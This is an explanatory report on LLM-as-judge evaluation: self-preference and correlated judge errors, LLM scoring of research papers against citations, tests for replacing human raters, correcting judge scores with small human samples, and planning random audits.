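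An LLM judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) tests this on questions with objectively correct answers. Stronger models showed more self-preference, but mostly because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a model chooses its own wrong answer, persisted on questions the model was bad at answering.

Some of that may not be favouritism either, because a judge that can't solve a question may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that accounting for this confound could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%.

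The inflated score matters more to a developer than its cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can arise without favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues used a judge model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. A model then gets credit for a wrong answer if the judge made the same mistake, and loses credit for a right answer if the judge got the question wrong.

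Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, stronger models correctly answer every question that weaker ones do, and two different models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The judge's accuracy estimates would then be as follows.

| System | True accuracy | Right, and judge agrees | Wrong, but judge agrees | Accuracy according to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
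| Weaker system | 60% | 60% | 12% | 72% |
| Copy of the judge | 80% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Stronger system | 95% | 80% | 3% | 83% |

The judge ranks a copy of itself above a much better system, and a perfect system would get only 80%. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Validations therefore also expire because a judge that worked well on last year's systems may underrate this year's if they are now stronger than the judge. Including a correct reference solution in the prompt should prevent much of the problem, but many tasks don't have one.

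### Errors that judges share

A judge from an unrelated company shows less self-preference, but it may still make many of the same mistakes as the system it evaluates. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

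Some overlap in errors is natural, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people probably choose them too. But models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Choosing the best model from each of several companies is therefore not a reliable way to get independent judges.

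Shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel provides about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Adding judges with the same correlation would never bring the total to five.

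Treating ten such judges as independent makes the margins of error too narrow, by a factor of about 1.7 in this example. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than the other only because the calculation ignored shared errors.

Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with "decision models" from two vendors, which are another kind of automatic judge. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. They may all have applied the scoring rules too literally, given top marks too rarely or picked up similar assumptions in training. Disagreement among the human raters could also explain part of the result.

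Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that models can agree because of a shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a preference for options in a certain position. When Arena's twelve judges were unanimous, they matched the votes 60.6% of the time. The mismatches could reflect either shared errors of this kind or noisy voting.

If each judge picked the better answer 65% of the time and their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict from twelve judges would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The voters would then have picked the better answer only about 61% of the time, even though the difference was clear enough for all twelve judges to agree. If the voters instead picked the better answer 75% of the time, the unanimous verdicts would be right only about 71% of the time, so the judges would share many errors.

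A second person's vote on each of these comparisons would help decide between the two explanations. If most people sided with the judges on every comparison, or were evenly split, two voters could agree at most about 61% of the time. A higher rate would mean that on some comparisons most people preferred the answer that all twelve judges rejected. The judges would then be wrong about what people like, though they might still be right about which answer was more accurate.

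LLM judges are easier to check against human ratings than citation metrics are. Survey respondents who know a journal's impact factor may let it affect their ratings, but Chatbot Arena's voters never see a judge's verdict. The judges' common origin makes them agree with one another but doesn't automatically make them agree with the voters, so blind human ratings can expose errors the judges share.

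### Language models that score research papers

Some studies compare LLM scores, citations and expert opinion on the same research. In the largest, Thelwall gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 107,212 journal articles from the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, with instructions based on those for the human assessors. ChatGPT scored each article five times, and Thelwall averaged the results. The assessors' grades for individual articles no longer existed, so Thelwall compared each article's score with the average grade of all the articles from the same department.

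Across all the articles, GPT-4o's scores correlated with this measure at 0.420, compared with 0.223 for citations adjusted for field and year. ChatGPT did better than citations in 26 of 34 fields when the citation data ended in early 2021, and in 21 when citations had almost four more years to build up. ChatGPT had a clear statistical advantage in nine fields, including psychology, engineering and business, while citations had one only in physics.

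Both correlations would probably be higher if individual grades were available, because a department's average is a poor guide to the quality of any one of its articles. Thelwall once had access to the individual grades and calculated how well they correlated with the department averages. If ChatGPT were responding only to the quality of each article, its correlation with those averages could not exceed that of the individual grades, but in one field it did. ChatGPT may therefore be partly recognising the topics in which strong departments specialise.

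Correlations for single fields also depend on which articles the researchers choose. An earlier study, *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024), used up to 200 articles per field and found correlations ranging from −0.12 in clinical medicine to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, with 0.08 in philosophy. It took articles only from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments, which raises correlations by widening the range of quality. The correlation for clinical medicine was negative because the few departments sampled had unusual specialities, and it became positive when later work included nearly all the articles.

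There is a small risk that ChatGPT had seen the answers, since the departments' results are public. Thelwall thinks this unlikely, because the prompts didn't name the department and the model would have had to combine a spreadsheet with a separate website. An earlier study of 51 papers with private scores also found a positive correlation (0.66).

A newer model, ChatGPT-5 mini, did better still. Thelwall (2026), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, reports that its scores aligned more closely with research quality than citations did in 31 of 34 fields when departments' averages were compared, with correlations of up to 0.905.

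ChatGPT's advantage over citations is smaller for journals. When Thelwall and Kousha averaged ChatGPT's scores for each journal's articles, the averages had a median correlation of 0.641 with national journal rankings across 25 fields, and citation rates did about as well. The main exception was mathematics, where the correlation was 0.824 for ChatGPT and 0 for citations. The table gives the median correlation with each country's list.

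| | Finland | Norway | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's average scores | 0.682 | 0.635 | 0.708 |
| Citation rates | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.733 |

Citations did better than ChatGPT only on the Polish list, the only one of the three that Thelwall and Kousha describe as a mixture of citation data and expert opinion. They suggest the Polish list may give less weight to national concerns. A simpler explanation is that citations predict a ranking better when they have helped to determine it.

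ChatGPT's averages often matched citation rates more closely than they matched the experts' national rankings. In 15 of the 25 fields, the correlation with citations was at least 0.75. The rankings have only a few grades, which limits how high a correlation with them can go. Still, ChatGPT and citation rates probably have something in common that the rankings don't fully share, so their agreement with each other is no substitute for asking experts.

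None of this means that ChatGPT can review a paper. Thelwall calls its scores guesses, since it is given only the title and abstract, and its results get worse when it is given the full text. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) notes that LLM scores tend to cluster around one value, so the order of the scores is more useful than the scores themselves. Thelwall and Yaghi found that ChatGPT tends to give higher scores in most health and physical sciences than in other fields, which would distort comparisons between disciplines. Even for the research environment statements, where the correlation was above 0.7 in 14 of 34 fields, Kousha and Thelwall doubt that anyone would consider ChatGPT's scores close enough to experts' to give it the whole task.

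The results do show that the poor record of citations in some fields is not a good reason to expect the same of LLM judges, because a method that reads even the abstract can pick up information that citations miss. But researchers did not write these abstracts to get high scores from ChatGPT. The advantage might shrink if universities started to use the scores, because an author can rewrite an abstract in an afternoon, whereas gaining citations usually requires other people's cooperation.

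### When the experts are wrong

If experts and citations disagree about a journal, nobody can look up which is right, but some AI outputs do have right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 unpublished research problems, collected from physicists, to AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as web search and code. A leading expert could solve most of the problems in about a day or less.

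OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several of the problems. The researchers went back to the experts who had contributed these problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answers were right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If the researchers had treated the original solutions as final, each error would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

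Checking only the disagreements can't reveal an error that the expert and the AI share. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors somewhat more likely. But the answers were hard to guess, so two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong answer.

Chandra and colleagues avoided using an LLM judge, calling it "an extraneous source of error". Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so a judge would have to decide whether two versions were equivalent. The team instead gave values for the quantities in each formula and asked for a number. For example, one problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical type of particle, turn into light in a solid. The final version specified the material's properties and asked for the rate at two particle masses.

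A numerical check can catch an error that a fluent explanation might hide. In one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two agents used formulas that are valid only in five dimensions and got the wrong final number, though the derivation might have persuaded a judge.

People still have to write a clear question. Two of the problems left a convention unspecified, so the answer key had to allow more than one choice. Another was hard to turn into a number, and none of the agents solved it.

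A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", about random networks. Both solutions come with formal proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on a referee's opinion. People only need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Software tests do a similar job for code, although they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

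### Correct answers and popular ones

A checker can establish that an answer is correct but not that the question was worth asking. Chandra and colleagues observe that physicists broadly, though far from unanimously, agree on which problems are interesting. They report from experience, not measurement, that agents asked to propose problems focus too much on details that people find dull. A calculation could not settle this, because "interesting" here means interesting to physicists.

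What a disagreement between an LLM judge and people means therefore depends on what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Standard | If the judge and people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Is this calculation, program or proof correct? | Recalculation, software test or proof checker | Either may be wrong, and a check can often show which |
| Is this medical or legal advice sound? | Expert opinion and, in some cases, later results | Either may be wrong, and it may be hard to tell which |
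| Which answer do users prefer? | Users' opinions | The judge is wrong, unless the raters were too few or unrepresentative |

Journal surveys can belong to either of the last two rows. Researchers' opinions define a journal's reputation, but they are only fallible evidence of how carefully the journal checks its articles.

The same distinction affects the choice between two of Han and Kim's judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the voters more closely, so a developer who wants to predict which chatbot people will like should choose it. The votes can't show which judge is better at identifying the more accurate chatbot.

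Many outputs need to be judged by more than one standard. If a chatbot explains a mathematics problem to a student, a program can check the final answer, while students are the best judges of whether the explanation is clear. A single vote for the better response mixes correctness with clarity, so developers should measure them separately. An LLM judge is most useful for assessing clarity, which no program can check, but its verdicts on clarity also most need checking against people's judgments.

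## Deciding whether to replace, combine or correct

Once a developer knows how closely an LLM judge agrees with people, they still have to decide whether to use it alone, combine it with human ratings, or correct its scores using a small sample of human ratings. Each option is appropriate under different conditions.

| Role of the judge | What the developer needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sole measure | Evidence that the judge does about as well as another human rater on the outputs it will score, and regular audits | Nobody notices when the judge goes wrong |
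| One of several measures | Measures with different errors, and a rule for settling disagreements | Errors that the measures share |
| Corrected by people | A random sample of human ratings for every system compared | A sample too small to give a precise answer |

### A test for replacing human raters

Calderon and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge can replace human raters. It compares the judge with each rater in turn to see which of the two better matches the other raters.

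1. At least three people rate a random sample of 50 to 100 outputs, and the judge rates the same outputs.
2. Leave out one person, say Anna. For each output, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as Anna, and the share who gave the same answer as the judge. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the other people's ratings instead.
3. Count how often the judge matched the others at least as well as Anna did, and how often Anna matched them at least as well as the judge did. A tie counts for both.
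4. Subtract a margin, epsilon, from Anna's share, because human ratings cost more. The judge wins if its share is higher than Anna's reduced share by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. The winning rate, omega, is the proportion of people the judge beats. The judge passes if omega is at least 0.5.

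Suppose that, on 100 outputs, the judge matches the others better than Anna on 20, Anna does better on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 75% and Anna's is 80%. With an epsilon of 0.2, the judge has to beat 60%. It does so by 15 points, with a standard error of about 7, and a lead that large would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. With an epsilon of 0.1, it has to beat 70%, and its lead of 5 points could easily be luck.

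Calderon and colleagues set epsilon at 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled but not expert, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The same ratings could therefore count as a win for the judge if the human rater is a doctor and a loss if she is a crowd worker. That makes sense on cost grounds, since doctors are expensive, but a judge can then pass even if it rates somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Someone who cares more about accuracy than cost should choose a smaller epsilon before seeing the results.

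On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six language models tested passed with some way of prompting it. With a plain prompt, none passed on expert comparisons from MT-Bench. Within one dataset, all the models that could read images passed when rating the colours of skin lesions but struggled with the lesions' shapes. A developer who wants a judge to rate both accuracy and tone should therefore test it on each separately.

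### What the test can miss

The winning rate is only informative if each person has rated enough outputs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, so the judge had little chance of a statistically significant win over any of them, however good it was. The researchers instead reported how often the judge matched the group at least as well as the person left out. This average is more stable with so few ratings per person, but has no agreed pass mark.

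*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Calderon, is a later version for ratings collected from many different people. It starts with three human ratings of each output and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one rating of each output with the judge's, measures agreement again, and repeats the process on several hundred random resamples of the data. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If alpha is 0.60 among people, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04. The judge passes if the fall stays within the limit in at least 95% of the resamples.

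Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt for the dataset, but choosing the best prompt after seeing the results overstates how well the judges perform. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. In simulations of that size, it accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

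One dataset consisted of photographs with known labels, so answers could be checked for accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Most datasets have no such labels, and a pass is then informative only if the people agree with one another to some extent. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once agreement among people fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were under that threshold, including one on synthetic speech where agreement was 0.01. A judge can replace raters like these without lowering agreement, but the developer still learns almost nothing about which speech is better.

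An LLM judge can also fail when people agree closely with each other. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed at 0.90, but replacing one human rating with a judge's lowered agreement to at most 0.61.

Both tests favour judges that give the majority's answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the most common answer earns a perfect score when the ratings are categories. That suits a developer who needs one verdict per output. But if most raters are young and the product is for older people, a judge could pass by matching the young raters. Omar and colleagues suggest then running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three ratings of every output from each group. Neither test can detect a bias that the judge shares with all its human raters.

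### Passing on human work and failing on AI work

An LLM judge that passes a test on one kind of output may fail on another. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the Alternative Annotator Test to long answers to German law exam questions. They selected 45 answers: 15 by people working without AI, 15 by people allowed to use it, and 15 by AI systems. Three of five reviewers graded each answer without knowing who wrote it, and the person who set the question graded it too. The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, which used the same marking scheme and a model answer.

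The judge did well on the usual measures. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average and were neither higher nor lower overall. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

Nagl and colleagues tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer by comparing how far the judge's grades and each reviewer's grades were from the question setter's. The judge passed on human-written answers, with a winning rate of 0.60, but its winning rate on AI-written answers was 0.00. When the reviewers' own grades were the standard, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on human-written answers, again at 0.60, while four other judges failed. All six did worse on AI-written answers.

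Both the pass and the fail are uncertain, because with five reviewers, beating one more or one fewer changes omega by 0.2, and the main judge's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 0.95. The reviewers graded an average of only nine AI-written answers each, far below the recommended 50 to 100, so even a good judge might not have beaten them. Still, the judge's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on AI-written answers, at 0.64, which suggests at least some of the drop is real. Someone who wants to rank AI systems can't rely on a test that used answers written by students.

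### Using several measures together

Research assessors have mostly kept experts in charge and let them look at citations. *The Metric Tide* concluded in 2015 that metrics "should support, not supplant, expert judgement". In the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, 11 of the 34 expert panels could consult citation counts, and none could use journal impact factors. The next exercise, REF 2029, again relies on expert panels to grade research. Business schools rank journals in a similar way. Subject experts set the grades in the Academic Journal Guide, the best-known list in Britain, after looking at citation data.

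This arrangement leaves the final decision to someone who can overrule a misleading number. It works less well if the number sways the expert, so human evaluators should rate the outputs before they see the judge's scores.

Some assessors combine the measures with a fixed formula instead, but averaging two biased measures doesn't remove the bias. If a judge passes 5% too many answers and people's ratings are accurate, an equally weighted average still passes 2.5% too many. For a ranking, the result depends on how the biases are related. Suppose a journal survey's scores are each journal's quality plus a bias. If quality has a variance of 1 between journals and the bias has a variance of 0.5, the survey's correlation with quality is 1/√1.5, or 0.82. The table shows the effect of averaging the survey with a citation score.

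| Bias in the citation score | Citation score's correlation with quality | Average's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as the survey's, but unrelated to it | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Same size, and correlated with the survey's at 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Four times the variance, and unrelated | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Averaging helps in the first row because citations are as likely to underrate as to overrate a journal that the survey overrates. Averaging barely helps if both measures overrate the same journals, for example because respondents have looked up the impact factors. In the last row, the average is worse than the survey alone. Giving the citation score less weight would solve that, but choosing the right weight requires knowing how biased each measure is, which can't be determined from the two measures alone.

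A panel of LLM judges is usually closest to the second row, because the judges share many errors. A person and an LLM judge are more likely to make different mistakes, so they are better to combine.

Combining human and LLM ratings saves little money if people still have to rate every output. A cheaper arrangement is to replace one of several human raters with the judge. Omar and colleagues' test is well suited to checking this because it measures what happens when the judge supplies one rating in three. Another option is to call in a second person only when the first person and the judge disagree. Italy's research agency similarly sent articles to reviewers when the articles' citations conflicted with their journals' impact factors. This approach puts the extra effort where it is most likely to change a verdict, but it misses any mistake that the person and the judge share.

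### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

If a developer needs an average, such as the share of answers that are good enough, people don't have to rate everything. Suppose a judge passes 72% of 10,000 outputs, and people rate a random 300 of them, with these results:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 186 | 30 | 216 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 69 | 84 |
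| Total | 201 | 99 | 300 |

The judge disagrees with people on 45 outputs, or 15% of the sample. It passes 72% of the sample while people pass 67%, so its pass rate is 5 points too high. Subtracting those 5 points from its pass rate on all 10,000 outputs gives a corrected estimate of 67%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

The estimate would be the same here if the developer ignored the judge and simply used the people's pass rate. What the judge adds is precision. With 300 human ratings alone, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33/300), or 0.027. The corrected estimate has two sources of error: the judge scored a limited number of outputs, and people checked only some of them. Its standard error is

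√(variance of the judge's verdicts/10,000 + variance of the difference between judge and people/300).

The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.2016. The difference is 1 when only the judge passes an output, −1 when only people do, and 0 when they agree, so its variance is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475. The standard error is about 0.023. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 430 human ratings, so using the judge saves about 130 ratings.

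Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 300 human ratings, so having the judge score a million outputs instead of 10,000 would barely reduce that error.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that weights the judge's scores. With a weight of 0 the developer ignores the judge, and with a weight of 1 the developer uses the calculation above. Any weight chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even if the judge is biased, but the choice affects its precision. The best weight in this example is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 0.021 and makes the 300 ratings worth about 510.

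A simpler method gives the same result. Because the judge passed 72% of all the outputs, the developer can pick 216 at random from those it passed and 84 from those it failed, have people rate them, and take the plain average of the human ratings. The standard error is again about 0.021, because the sample can no longer contain too many outputs that the judge passed or failed by chance. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the judge's scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

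### How much human effort a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the possible saving depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and people's. However many outputs the judge scores, it can multiply the value of the human ratings by at most

1/(1 − r²).

In the example, r² is about 0.42, so the limit is 1.74. The 300 human ratings could never be worth more than about 520.

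Dorner and colleagues prove that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the system being judged gives a good answer. In that case the judge can at most double the value of the human ratings. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the judge agrees with people on 85% of outputs and the system passes only 67%, but the judge still less than doubles the value of the human ratings.

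The condition is more likely to hold for the best AI systems. Suppose a system's answers are good 90% of the time and a judge agrees with people on 88% of them, wrongly passing 6% and wrongly failing 6%. This judge agrees with people more often than the earlier one and isn't biased on average, but r² is only 0.11, so 300 human ratings would be worth at most about 340. Most of the agreement comes from both the judge and people passing nearly everything, so the judge's ratings are little help in identifying the bad answers.

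In Dorner and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's saving on MT-Bench was always less than twofold. On a multiple-choice exam, the saving from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded twofold only when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. These are 2024 models, but the limit is mathematical, so it still applies to a newer judge if the systems it judges have also improved. The saving can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four.

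The limit applies to the number of human ratings needed for an unbiased estimate. A developer who trusts the judge without correction needs no human ratings, but the estimate may be wrong by an unknown amount. With 85% agreement, the judge's pass rate could be up to 15 points too high or too low.

### Planning the number of human ratings

Teams often collect human ratings to validate a judge and then leave them out of the main analysis. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues that they should instead plan from the start to have the judge rate everything and people rate a random part. The method is known as two-stage sampling. If n* is the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, and the judge scores N outputs, the number of human ratings needed with the judge is

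n = (1 − r²) / (1/n* − r²/N).

In one of Kim's examples, r² is 0.7 and a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. Having the judge score more outputs can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below 60.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points. That would take about 940 human ratings without the judge, or about 570 if the judge also scored 10,000 outputs. The developer needs a pilot study to estimate r², and should collect more ratings than the formula gives, because the final estimate will be less precise than planned if the pilot's estimate of r² is too high.

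Having people rate a larger share of the outputs on which the judge is least reliable can reduce the number of human ratings needed. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the quality they were rating. In another of Kim's examples, r² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The most efficient plan has people rate 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Rating the same share of each half would take about 101. Unequal sampling saves only about seven ratings here, so it is worthwhile only if the judge is much better at some kinds of output than at others.

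Comparing two systems takes more human ratings than assessing one. With 300 ratings per system and a judge like the one in the example, the difference between the systems' corrected pass rates has a margin of error of about 6 points. Both systems need human ratings because a correction that works for one model may not work equally well for another, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

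### Reusing a correction on new systems

Collecting several hundred human ratings for every new prompt would be slow, so developers would like to reuse an earlier correction. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Landesberg and Narayan, describes how to reuse one and check that it still works. The developer uses ratings of one system to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected ratings. The curve never gives a higher score a lower rating. People then rate about 50 to 200 outputs from each new system. If their ratings have the same average as the converted scores, the developer can use the curve. If not, the developer either refits it or reports no absolute score for that system.

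In the experiment on Chatbot Arena prompts, a version that also accounted for answer length ranked pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time on average. With reference ratings for only 5% of the outputs, accuracy could reach 99% at a fourteenth of the cost of rating everything. The raw judge scores already ranked 91% of pairs correctly, partly because one of the five systems was deliberately bad and easy to place last. The correction made far more difference to the scores than to the rankings. In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

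The reference ratings came from GPT-5, not people, and are probably easier to predict than human ratings. GPT-5 also cost only about 16 times as much as the cheap judge, and that ratio would be different for human raters.

The reference sample has to be random. In a further test, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve on comparisons in which one side won 30% of the time, then applied it to comparisons in which that side won 51% of the time. The estimate was about 14 percentage points too low. A developer who fits the correction on outputs that users have complained about could make a similar error.

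Human ratings are also a less sensitive check than GPT-5's scores on a fine scale. If the ratings are pass-or-fail and the judge disagrees with people 15% of the time, the margin of error on the judge's bias is about 11 points with 50 ratings, 5 points with 200 and 3 points with 600. Fifty ratings would have been enough to show that the converted scores for the deliberately bad system were 31 points too high, but they would probably miss a bias of 5 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two good systems.

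### Why audits have to be random

A team that stops collecting human ratings can't tell when the judge stops working. Schultzberg describes how this happens when a company releases high-scoring changes without an A/B test and measures the effect on customers only for changes with middling scores. If high-scoring changes stop helping customers, the remaining A/B tests may look the same as before. The remedy is to test a random share of the high-scoring changes too. If the company also rejects changes because of low scores, it may want to test some of those.

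The same problem arises with single outputs. In the sample of 300, the judge was too generous, since it passed 30 bad answers and rejected only 15 good ones. A team that had people review only the 84 rejected answers would find the 15 good ones but none of the 30 bad ones that passed. It would conclude that the judge was too strict, and might loosen the judge's instructions.

Repeated audits make false alarms more likely. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A team that keeps adding ratings until the result looks clear will also reach a wrong conclusion more often than its confidence level implies. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops confidence intervals that remain valid no matter when the team stops. A simpler precaution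 is to fix the dates and sizes of the audits in advance and use a stricter threshold for each one.

### A checklist for audits

The numbers below assume pass-or-fail ratings and a judge that disagrees with people on about 15% of outputs. They would be higher for a less accurate judge.

1. **Before relying on the judge.** Have at least three people independently rate about 100 outputs from the current AI systems, and run one of the replacement tests. If agreement among the people is below 0.2, improve the instructions or find better-qualified raters before testing any judge. Then have people rate about 300 random outputs from each system to measure the judge's bias.
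2. **Setting a limit.** Decide how large a bias would change a decision. If the team would release a system for a gain of 4 points, a difference of 4 points in the judge's bias between the old and new versions is already too much.
3. **When to audit.** Repeat the check whenever the judge model or its prompt changes, when a new kind of system or question appears, and after anyone has optimised a system against the judge's scores. Between these events, audit on a fixed schedule, because a provider may update a model without saying so.
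4. **How many ratings to keep collecting.** Use about 200 per system to look for a large bias, and 600 or more if a few points matter. Draw them at random from everything the judge scored, including the outputs it passed. Keep them out of any work on the judge's prompt.
5. **When to continue.** Rely on the judge only if the whole confidence interval for its bias is within the limit. A small audit that finds no significant bias is not enough. If the interval is partly outside the limit, collect more ratings before making a decision that depends on the score.
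6. **When to stop.** End the substitution if the whole interval is outside the limit, if people clearly prefer a system that the judge ranks lower, or if the judge fails a replacement test that had enough ratings to detect a good judge. Decisions should then go back to human ratings. If the judge's verdicts still correlate with people's, it can keep scoring outputs with a new correction for each system. If they don't, it saves no human ratings and the team should drop it.
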